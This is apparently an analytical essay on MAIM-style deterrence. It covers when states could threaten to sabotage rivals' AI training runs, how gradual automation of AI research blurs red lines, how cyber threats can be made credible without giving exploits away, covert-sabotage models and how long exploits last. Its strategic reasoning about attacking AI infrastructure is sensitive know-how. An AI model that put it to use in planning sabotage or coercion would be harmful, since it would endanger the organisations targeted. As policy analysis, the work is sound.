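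Arnold's example of a missed warning is a powerful new model design that American spies never hear about. They might also hear about it too late. Suppose they become suspicious a month into a run, need six weeks to confirm their suspicion, and then wait two more weeks for a decision. That would leave about two months for sabotage in a five-month run, but a 19-day run would finish before they became suspicious.

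A government that expects defeat in the AI race to be permanent will worry more about missing a forbidden run than about attacking a permitted one. Arnold thinks this could make both sides attack early, each fearing that the other is about to do the same. The pressure to attack early depends on how much winning the race matters. A government that shares Fearon's view that AGI won't defeat nuclear deterrence can wait for better evidence.

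### Using threats to win inspections

Inspectors inside the data centres would reduce both kinds of error. But Abecassis's circularity objection applies here, because the threat of sabotage is meant to make states accept inspections and is weak without them.

A threat of sabotage might persuade states to accept inspections even before inspections make forbidden training easier to detect. Spies will catch some forbidden projects, so the threat carries some weight from the start. Accepting inspections is also a smaller demand than stopping training, so a weaker threat might be enough. The threatening state could even make refusal the trigger, by threatening to sabotage any data centre above a certain size whose owner turns inspectors away. It could detect a refusal without knowing anything about the chips inside.

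A state that threatened to sabotage any site that refused inspection would be threatening many sites that were doing nothing wrong. Their owners would have a legitimate reason to refuse, since a rival's inspectors might learn valuable secrets, so refusal would be weak evidence of a forbidden training run. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell what the chips were computing, a problem that any AI treaty would face too.

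### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the law constrains people with deliberately loose words like "reasonable". They consider tax law, which tries to avoid such words, unusually fragile.

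Vagueness has a real advantage. If the threatener forbids runs above an exact size, the target can safely go right up to it, whereas a cautious government will keep some distance from a line it can't locate. In the case of the power grid, keeping that distance is free. No country blacks out another in the course of ordinary business, and a state that never tries loses no income. (It is also hard to know whether the vague threat protected the grid, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone.)

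The forbidden AI research is an extension of what every frontier company already does for profit. A company that wants to stay well clear of automated research has to give up some of the AI assistance its competitors use. The company's managers, not the threatened government, decide from day to day how close to get. Wildeford and Delaney note that people regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A target will probably see a threat against its software industry as an excuse for attacking a competitor.

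The comparison with law has a similar weakness. Courts define "reasonable" over many decisions, and people who disagree can appeal. A state threatening sabotage would interpret its own rule, and the target would learn that interpretation only when its data centre failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, and they expect governments to clarify their lines by talking. Such talks are possible. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. If talking fails, Hendrycks and Khoja say, a mild early attack can show the target that it has crossed a line. That works only if the target realises that it has been attacked, and by whom.

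### How automated is AI research already?

Abecassis and Wildeford both worry about "salami slicing", in which a state reaches a forbidden goal through steps that are each too small to justify a response. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research is becoming automated through small steps like these.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research and development AI now does. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and Slack messages from July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Its AI, Claude, analyzed how people and AI shared the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

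Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. The exact figures are open to doubt because Claude rated its own involvement, but grading alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic at the company's invitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that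 AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

These findings pose a problem for the preferred red line under MAIM, fully autonomous AI research. Anthropic had none in August, so it had not crossed that line, yet its research may already have been progressing at double speed. METR (2026) had raised this possibility in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

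Moving the line back to a certain amount of acceleration doesn't make a crossing easy to detect. Anthropic's own safety policy sets such a line at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version allowed that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra,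 2026) concludes from METR's assessment that the company seems to have crossed it already.

So even a company with all the data struggled to tell whether it had crossed a threshold set by its own numerical rule. Anthropic also made METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from a few stolen documents.

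A state trying to detect a forbidden training run might have to work from a single published number. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and the cause of the faster progress is also disputed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same change in training methods arriving later. An outside observer might therefore be unable to tell an ordinary improvement in training from the start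 of recursive self-improvement.

### How long would the threatener have?

If the target is progressing at twice the old pace, it makes as much progress during the eight weeks of confirming and deciding in the earlier example as it used to make in sixteen. The researchers' work inside the company may have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms alone doubled the overall pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments, so Cotra estimates that the work must have sped up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

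Cotra says that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. If Davidson is right, there may still be months between full automation and superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. But the target could have built up much of its lead before full automation.

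Gradual automation gives observers a trend to track. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. A rival could start preparing now, but only because Anthropic chose to publish the figures, and a project that feared sabotage would keep such figures secret.

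Abecassis would therefore put the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. A foreign intelligence service could watch both from outside, and the threatening state would have far longer to respond. But the target would have to give up a lot more. CNAS judges that AGI isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, so a ban on large data centres would mostly deprive China of ordinary, useful AI. The threatening state would have to threaten more harm to outweigh that loss.

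## Proving a cyber capability without giving it away

To deter a forbidden training run, the threatening state has to convince the target that the threatening state's hackers could ruin it. The target acts on its own estimate of *e*, the chance that an attack succeeds in the earlier arithmetic. Most things the threatening state can do to raise that estimate also lower the true chance.

States advertise their weapons with parades, air shows and missile tests, as Neuman and Poznansky (2016) point out in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*. A rival that watches a missile test learns roughly what the missile can do, but the missile still works. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw the victim doesn't know about, so demonstrating the attack can make it useless. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, adds that a missile threatens everything within range, whereas a state with excellent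 hackers may have no way into the system it cares about. The state can't be sure it has a way in until its hackers have tried.

### Silence, a vague threat or a specific one

A threatener that finds a flaw in the cooling software at the target's largest data centre can keep quiet, make a general threat, or describe the flaw.

If a state keeps its ability to sabotage AI training secret, the attack will still work but can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares this to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth after an American nuclear attack, but tells no one about it. If the threatening state says only that it can ruin training runs, it gives nothing away, but a state with no exploit could say the same. If the threatening state describes the flaw it would exploit, the target can check that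 the flaw is real and then repair it, so the attack no longer works.

Green and Long describe a Cold War case. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the Americans took years to recover even part of the ability.

According to Passchier (2020), *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applies the usual conditions for coercion to cyberspace. The cooling flaw shows how these conditions can conflict, because a threat communicated clearly enough to be credible lets the target fix the flaw and avoid the harm. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) summarises Borghard and Lonergan as largely concluding that coercion is less likely to work in cyberspace.

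Lonergan and Poznansky note that a state that uses an exploit for coercion may lose a tool it could have used for spying. A state threatening sabotage may rely on the access that exploit provides to find out what the target is training. By proving that it can attack, it may lose both the attack and some of its ability to detect the next forbidden run.

Libicki expects a predictable threat to deter more than a vague one with the same average harm, even though the vague threat could lead the target to imagine the worst. A government that is tempted to defy a powerful rival is probably optimistic already, and it can tell itself that an unproven cyberattack will fail or do little damage. It is harder to dismiss an air raid that way. A government that is betting its future on winning an AI race is likely to be this kind of optimist.

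### Spending one exploit to suggest others

Neuman and Poznansky propose a solution they call swaggering. The threatener privately sends the target's leaders its demand and the details of a flaw they didn't know about. The threatener doesn't use the flaw, and the target is free to repair it. The threat comes from whatever other exploits the threatener still has.

The two authors think the target would infer from this that someone who can find one such flaw has probably found others at least as damaging. They also think that giving up an expensive exploit shows resolve, and that giving up a very good one shows the threatener cares a lot about the dispute. Because the message is private, the target can give in without humiliation. That would help when stopping a training run halfway, which is otherwise a conspicuous retreat.

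But a state with only one exploit could disclose it to suggest that it has more. Suppose that using the exploit in secret would delay the target by a month, while scaring the target into giving up would be worth a year's delay. The bluff is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-twelve chance of working. A target that understands this can't conclude much from a single disclosure. The threatener could reveal three or four flaws, which fewer bluffers could do, but that would use up those exploits.

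Neuman and Poznansky also acknowledge that different attacks may rely on the same way into a system, so a target that closes it may unknowingly stop several of them. This worries them somewhat less because Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said that attackers often have to handcraft a tool for a specific target. Such tools would be less likely to fail together, but they would also make swaggering less convincing, because a tool built for one system proves little about the threatener's tools for other systems.

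The target might also misread the message. Neuman and Poznansky point out that telling a rival about a flaw, without any threat, can be a gesture of goodwill. They also don't expect cyber threats to win large concessions, because no country would give up territory to avoid a blackout. They suggest using such threats over lesser interests, but under MAIM, states would use them over what a government may consider its most important interest.

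### Old operations, smaller targets and calling cards

The state making the threat could take credit for a finished operation instead of giving up a working exploit. Libicki observes that the United States never claimed responsibility for the Stuxnet attack on Iran, although a state trying to build a reputation for deterrence might have wanted the credit.

A state that claimed responsibility for past sabotage would give away little if the exploits it used no longer worked. But the claim would be weak evidence that it could sabotage an AI project with different equipment and newer defences. And since states can claim to have caused accidents they had nothing to do with, a sceptical target would want details that only the attacker could know. Those details might help the target defend against the attacker's current methods.

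A fresh attack on a less important target would be better evidence. Libicki thinks the best argument for the power of cyberattacks would be real ones against foreign systems, but warns that success against one system gives little confidence about another. The threatener would therefore want a test target that closely resembles the real one. If it wrecked a training run on a small cluster owned by the same company as the real target, the company's managers would surely take notice, but its engineers would also study the attack and protect the large cluster. An attack on an unrelated bank would teach the engineers much less, but wouldn't show that the threatener could damage a training run.

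The threatener could also break in, do no damage, and let the target find out. *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a RAND study of such demonstrations (Libicki, 2013), describes the most obvious method, which is to hack the system, "leave a calling card", and hope that somebody passes it on to the country's leaders (quoted in Harris, 2013, *Hacking for Changing*). In AI, the people who find the card would probably work for a private company, and they might remove the intruder without ever telling the government that the break-in was a threat.

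Even if the government does hear about the intrusion, it may not learn how much damage the intruder could do. Harris reports the study's warning that getting into a system is not the same as making it fail. An intruder who leaves a note on one of the target's servers has shown access, but the target still doesn't know whether the intruder could reach the saved checkpoints or do damage that its engineers couldn't repair by the next morning.

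Libicki suggests that a state can also undermine a rival's trust in its data merely by hinting that it has already corrupted them. A company that received such a hint might have to recheck its training data or wonder whether its finished model was sound. The state would not need to reveal how it got in, or even to have got in. But the tactic probably wouldn't work for long, because a company that had spent a month looking for damage that wasn't there would take the next hint less seriously.

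### Relying on reputation

A state with a strong enough reputation may not need to demonstrate its capabilities. Barack Obama said of American cyber capabilities in 2015 that "we're still the best at this", and Libicki notes that Stuxnet and the documents leaked by Edward Snowden made the American arsenal look impressive. Any country that angers the United States has to consider a cyberattack as a possible response, even if no one has threatened one.

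This kind of reputation survives when a target repairs one flaw. But it is evidence only of general hacking skill, and the target wants to know whether its own data centre is vulnerable. The target may also respond by improving its defences. Libicki argues that in the long run a cyber threat can be no more frightening than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level. If the target can reduce it that far for a tenth of what it hopes to gain from the AI, a threat to destroy the whole gain works more like a 10% tax.

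A state's own leaders may not know what they can credibly threaten. Green and Long describe how the American government restricts knowledge of its secret capabilities to small groups of officials. Even in classified war games, many players learn only that a capability exists and have to trust that it will work, which one participant compared to "magic pixie dust". A president who knows this little will find it hard to sound certain in a crisis.

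### Naming a flaw that takes too long to fix

The most promising approach is to choose a weakness that the target can't repair in time. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's later study of secret weapons, finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival may struggle to counter it.

A state loses less by revealing a capability when its adversary cannot easily counter it, as two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The Soviets learned from this that the Americans were listening, but the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were too slow and too politically powerful for their communications to be changed easily. But the United States apparently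 kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged program to interfere with Soviet military command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

An AI project might have weaknesses of the first kind. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting projects against every way a state could attack them would take a lot of time and effort and badly hurt a company's ability to compete. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Suppose a training run takes five months, and the data centre depends on vulnerable equipment that would take a year to replace. The threatener could describe the weakness on the first day of the run, and the developer couldn't replace the equipment before the run ended.

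However, the target can protect the equipment without replacing it. Disconnecting it from outside networks, guarding it, or monitoring it closely is much faster. A frontier AI company is also likely to react more quickly than the Soviet air defence forces did. The method therefore works best against weaknesses that are expensive to work around as well as slow to repair, and the threatener may not find any such weakness that would also let it ruin a training run. The target can also avoid the same weakness in its next data centre, so a threat that works this year may be useless against the project that worries the threatener most.

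Green and Long suggest that a state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States seems to have let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical information. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. This would be harder to do with a cyberattack, because the victim can examine its own damaged computers, while the Soviets had no stealth aircraft to take apart.

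### An accident carries no demand

All of these methods are meant to make the target believe in the attack. Covert sabotage, the second step on MAIM's escalation ladder, is instead usually meant to pass for an ordinary breakdown, so that the attacker can cause delay without starting an open conflict. But engineers who blame a bad batch of chips will order new ones, unaware that a foreign government wants them to stop.

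Vićić and colleagues distinguish covert operations, in which the attacker hides its identity, from clandestine ones, in which it also hides the attack. Either can damage a training run, but coercion normally requires the target to know that it is being harmed because of something it did, and that the harm will end if it changes course. The target of a clandestine attack learns neither. In a covert operation, the attacker can in principle communicate both by sending an anonymous demand, as ransomware gangs routinely do.

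A state might also communicate its message through a pattern of attacks. Vićić and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Joseph in which several states could be responsible for each attack and none admits to it. The victim eventually learns that a certain kind of behaviour is always followed by an attack.

A state training frontier models might take too long to infer from failed runs that it is being sabotaged. Suppose one large run in five fails badly by accident. Three failures in a row would then happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the target would have good reason to suspect sabotage. But if each run takes five months, those three failures would take more than a year. By then the threatener will have stopped three training runs through sabotage alone, and may no longer need coercion.

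### How hidden sabotage can help an open threat

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* presents a mathematical model in which secret sabotage makes the target pessimistic about its own project, rather than communicating anything. That pessimism makes the target more willing to give in to an open threat of something else, such as economic sanctions.

The two players are again the threatener and the target. The target has a project, such as a nuclear weapons program, that will succeed with probability *b*. Success is worth *V* to the target. The threatener openly demands that the target give up the project, and will impose sanctions that lower the target's payoff by *S* if it refuses. Giving up is worth zero, so a target that knew *b* would refuse whenever *bV* was greater than *S*.

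But the target doesn't know *b* and sees only a reading of how well the project is going. The reading equals *b* unless there is a cyberattack, which lowers it to *b*/(1 + *γ*), where *γ* measures how badly the attack distorts the reading. The model leaves out physical damage, so an attack makes the project look worse without changing its chance of success.

The target also doesn't know how good the threatener's hackers are. It thinks there is a chance *p* that they are weak. The authors concentrate on a case in which both kinds of threatener threaten sanctions, but only one with strong hackers finds an attack worth its cost. A target that sees a reading *θ* then estimates its chance of success as

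*θ* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *γ*)).

It adjusts the reading upwards, because sabotage may have lowered it. It gives up if the adjusted reading, multiplied by *V*, is less than *S*.

In an invented example, sanctions cost the target 30% of what success is worth, and an attack halves the reading (*γ* = 1). If cyberattacks didn't exist, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. With cyberattacks, the threshold depends on what the target believes about its rival.

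| Target's belief that the rival has strong hackers | Gives up under attack if its true chance is below | Gives up without an attack if its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

The attack works best on a target that hardly suspects it. In the top row, the target abandons a project that would have had a better than even chance of success. In the bottom row, the attack gains nothing because the target corrects for it exactly. If the threatener then stopped attacking, the target would still correct for sabotage and would give up only if its chance of success was below 15%. The threatener therefore has to keep attacking just to get the result it would have had if the attack didn't exist.

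A threatener with weak hackers always does worse than it would if cyberattacks didn't exist, because the target allows for attacks that the threatener can't carry out. Vićić and colleagues therefore advise states not to exaggerate their abilities.

The formula probably somewhat overstates how effective hidden sabotage is. It assumes the target keeps its original belief about its rival after seeing a low reading, although a low reading is a reason to suspect sabotage. If all values of *b* are initially equally likely, a target in the second row should raise its estimate that it is under attack from one-half to two-thirds. It would then give up below 36% rather than 40%, so the attack would still help, but by less.

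In the model, hidden sabotage can aid coercion only if the target is unsure both whether its project will work and whether anyone is interfering. The target must also be able to save something by giving up, such as the cost of sanctions or the money it hasn't yet spent.

Hidden sabotage is unlikely to convince an AI company that large training runs are impossible, even if its own keep failing. The company measures its model's progress throughout training and can see that its competitors' models work. Sabotage might be more effective against a new and unproven method. If a company's first experiments with the method went badly, its researchers could easily decide that the idea was wrong.

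Hidden sabotage is also less effective when the target values the AI highly. Even if the target suspects nothing, sabotage can't raise the threshold above (1 + *γ*) × *S*/*V*. If the target thinks the AI is worth 20 times the cost of sanctions, an attack that halves its readings makes it give up only when its true chance of success is below 10%. To stop a project with a 50% chance of success, the attack would have to make it look no more than a tenth as promising as it is.

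MAIM also undermines the second condition, because a target that has accepted that it is vulnerable will look for sabotage whenever a training run goes wrong. Something similar happened in Iran after Stuxnet became public. When a fire broke out at the Natanz nuclear site in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel, and the Israeli defence minister replied that not everything that happened in Iran was Israel's doing. Successfully advertising the ability to sabotage training therefore leaves a state with less to gain from making sabotage look like failure.

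### Does the target need to know who is threatening it?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if that state could never establish who was responsible. Borghard and Lonergan take nearly the opposite position, that "coercion in cyberspace requires attribution to be effective" (quoted in Blagden 2020, *Deterring Cyber Coercion*). Which position is right depends on whether the threatener wants to deter a project or to stop one.

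A government deciding whether to begin a project can weigh the risk of sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, just as a company can decide not to build a warehouse in a dangerous district without knowing who might rob it. Several possible attackers may deter better than one. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of ruining a training run, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%.

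Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence in advance doesn't require attribution. But deterrence should depend on the extra risk the target takes by crossing the red line, so general vulnerability isn't enough. If the target expects a 40% chance of losing a forbidden run and a 35% chance of losing a permitted one, obeying the rule lowers its risk by only five percentage points. Somebody has to make clear that the attacks will hit only forbidden runs. States could do that through public declarations without ever admitting to an individual attack, provided that they did leave permitted projects alone.

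A target can also reduce its general vulnerability by improving its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. A government that agreed with them might cancel its project, but it might equally spend more on security, which would slow the project without stopping it.

Compelling a particular state to abandon a training run in progress is harder to do anonymously. The target has to know that the damage is deliberate, what it must do, and by when. The sender could explain all this in an anonymous message and prove it was responsible by predicting the next failure. But the target would then know that someone was inside its systems and start searching for them, so the sender would face the revelation problem again.

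Assurance is even harder, because the target will want to know that the attacks will stop if it stops training, and an unnamed attacker can't promise that. In the example with three rivals, even a sincere promise from one would leave a 36% chance that one of the other two would ruin the run. Having several possible attackers makes the project riskier, but it also makes giving in to any one of them less worthwhile. The target also can't negotiate a mutual slowdown if it doesn't know who the other side is.

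Anonymity would not protect the threatening state very well anyway. Blagden argues that anyone who makes a coercive demand reveals what they want, and that the victim can retaliate against that interest without identifying the attacker. Russia, for example, could threaten something that all NATO members value without knowing which of them had attacked it. Similarly, a message ordering an American company to stop training would point to the few states that fear American AI and have the hackers to interfere with it.

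Blagden concedes that such retaliation could hit innocent states. The danger may be greater with AI, because many governments could share the demand to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to be alarmed if it lets AI design its own successors. If an anonymous attacker ordered the United States to halt such a project, Washington might well blame China when the attacker was a frightened ally.

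## How long an exploit lasts and whether it can be used twice

A threatener can lose an exploit without revealing it. The target may repair the flaw in a routine update, replace the machine that had it, or discover the intruder by chance. To deter the target, the threatener must remain able to carry out the attack for as long as the target might start a forbidden training run, which could be years.

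### Flaw, access and effect

An attack on a training run needs a flaw, a way into the network and a prepared effect, and these expire for different reasons.

Knowledge of a flaw becomes useless when the software's maker repairs it, sometimes without realising that it was dangerous. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), describes flaws that disappear when programmers rewrite the surrounding code, and "immortal" flaws in products that nobody maintains any more.

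Ablon and Bogart distinguish the exploit, which gets an intruder in, from the implant, which keeps the intruder there and carries out the operation. Repairing the flaw doesn't remove the implant, so the threatener can still have access after the repair. The threatener can also lose access while the flaw is still there, because the company replaces a server, changes its passwords or fires an insider who was helping.

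The effect is the part of an attack most closely tied to one system. Code written to disable a particular kind of equipment is useless once the company installs another kind. The computing power of the largest AI site is doubling every seven months, so a state preparing to sabotage a training run two years away may be preparing to attack a data centre that nobody has built yet.

All three parts of the attack have to work on the same day. If each has an 80% chance of lasting a year, and they fail independently, the attack has a 51% chance of lasting one year and a 26% chance of lasting two. The threatener can replace a part that fails, but only if it notices the failure, and checking whether an old way in still works risks alerting the target.

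Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as degree, because their ability to do harm is so temporary. Smeets attributes differences in lifespan to the flaw, the access, the payload (the part that produces the effect), and the skill and habits of attacker and defender. The paper concludes that short lifespans favour great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing expired weapons. It also concludes that short lifespans may explain why states use cyberweapons less than they use spying tools.

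### When "single-use" is accurate

An attacker can use a cyberweapon again, on the same victim or a different one, until the victim of the first attack fixes the flaw behind it. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what that victim must do: detect the attack, find the flaw, take the attacker's code apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a repair. Some strategists describe cyberweapons as single-use because they expect the victim to fix the flaw.

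It can take a long time to detect an exploit or patch the flaw it uses. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites one study in which the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days, and another in which about 30% of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month. Stuxnet escaped detection for 17 months. But when Iran hit 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days.

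An attacker that wants to reuse an exploit against a training run has reason to make the damage look like an ordinary breakdown, but it can't then use that damage to back up a demand. An exploit is most likely to be single-use when the attack is part of an open threat, because the target's engineers then know to search for the cause.

Even then, the threatener may lose only that exploit. It may be able to cause the same effect through another flaw, and may have a stock of them. In Ablon and Bogart's data, turning a newly found flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days, which is short compared with a five-month training run. Older equipment may also still have a flaw that newer versions don't.

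### Axelrod and Iliev's model

Axelrod and Iliev ask when an attacker should use a weapon that it may lose either way. The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake next year, only how often large stakes come up. Two properties of the weapon matter:

- **Persistence** (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- **Stealth** (*S*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does.

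The best policy is to set a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *δ* what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. With chance *q*, the attacker gains *G* and keeps the weapon with chance *S*. Otherwise it gains nothing and keeps the weapon with chance *P*. The value *W* of holding the weapon is therefore

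*W* = *q*(*G* + *δSW*) + (1 − *q*)*δPW*,

which rearranges to

*W* = *qG* / (1 − *δP* + *qδ*(*P* − *S*)).

The attacker chooses the threshold that makes *W* largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. They set *δ* at 0.9 and assume that using the weapon halves its chance of surviving. If the weapon's persistence is only 10%, the attacker should use it at once, whatever the roll. If its persistence is 90%, the attacker should wait for at least a 3. If the stakes instead double with each number, from 1 up to 32, rare events matter far more, and the attacker should wait for a 5 or a 6, which takes three years on average.

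Waiting to use an exploit is better when persistence is high, stealth is low, and the largest stakes are rare but enormous. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence expects enormous stakes, and an open attack has low stealth, so whether the state should wait depends mainly on persistence.

### Keeping a threat ready for two years

Suppose the threatener expects a forbidden training run in exactly two years and has an attack that would work on the target's data centre today. It could use the attack now on a permitted run, for a gain of *g*, or save it for the forbidden run, where success would be worth *F*. (In Axelrod and Iliev's model the attacker doesn't know when the large stakes will come. Fixing the date makes the arithmetic simpler.)

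If the threatener attacks now, the weapon has to survive being used and then survive another year unused, so attacking now is worth *g* + *δ*²*SPF*. Waiting is worth *δ*²*P*²*F*. The threatener does better to wait only if

*F*/*g* > 1 / (*δ*²*P*(*P* − *S*)).

With *δ* at 0.9 and *S* at half of *P*, as before:

| Persistence (*P*) | Chance the attack still works in two years | Waiting pays if the forbidden run matters at least |
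|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 3 times as much |
| 0.7 | 49% | 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10 times as much |
| 0.3 | 9% | 27 times as much |

A state making the threat might wait even under the conditions in the bottom row if it believes its survival is at stake, but its weapon would then probably fail.

The decay of exploits also changes the target's decision. In the earlier example, where detection, attack and success each had a 90% chance, a target that didn't fear cheating would stop if it risked more than 0.37 times what it hoped to gain. If persistence is 0.7 and the threatener replaces nothing, the chance of success falls from 90% to 44% after two years, and the target stops only if it risks more than 1.8 times what it hopes to gain. So a target that expects the attack to become less likely to work has good reason to postpone the run instead of abandoning it.

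Holding several exploits makes it more likely that at least one will still work when it is needed. If each has a 49% chance of lasting two years and they fail independently, five exploits give a 97% chance that at least one will last that long. But all five may stop working at once if the target moves to a new data centre.

### How long flaws used to last

Ablon and Bogart obtained unusually good evidence on how long exploits last. A private research group, which they call BUSBY, gave them records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once somebody else had publicly disclosed the flaw it used. They had good enough dates to estimate lifespans for 127 of the exploits.

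The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. Nothing about a flaw, such as the type of software it was in, clearly predicted how long its exploit would last.

The yearly figure understates the risk of losing a new exploit. If 5.7% were lost each year, 89% would last two years, but fewer than 75% did. Ablon and Bogart noticed that the exploits that were lost often went within their first year. Anyone threatening sabotage would probably do better to rely on a flaw that had already stayed secret for some time.

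Others thought flaws had shorter lives. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that different researchers rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, and 21.9% of those in Google's Android. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average life was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). If exploits stopped working at a constant rate, 14% would still work after two years with an average life of one year, compared with 75% with an average life of 6.9 years.

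Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the RAND sample was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured public disclosure, not secret discovery by rival spies. The second problem matters less for a sabotage threat, which still works if a third country finds the flaw and keeps quiet. It fails only if the target finds the flaw or somebody tells the software's maker.

All of these figures describe only flaws. They don't measure how long an intruder could stay inside a well-guarded network, or how long an attack prepared for that network would keep working.

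### AI starts finding the flaws

Until recently, software flaws lasted for years partly because few people had the skill and time to look for them. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and the numbers reported through most of 2025 were still in single or double digits. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 such flaws.

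Two months later Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software first. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

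A state might have kept flaws like these in reserve for decades. Robert Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, had been warning for more than a year about AI's ability to find flaws. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026) concluded that every body of code people rely on is now "a liability with a clock on it". The Cipher Brief expects companies to find and patch flaws that governments have held for years, which would cut intelligence agencies off from some of their sources.

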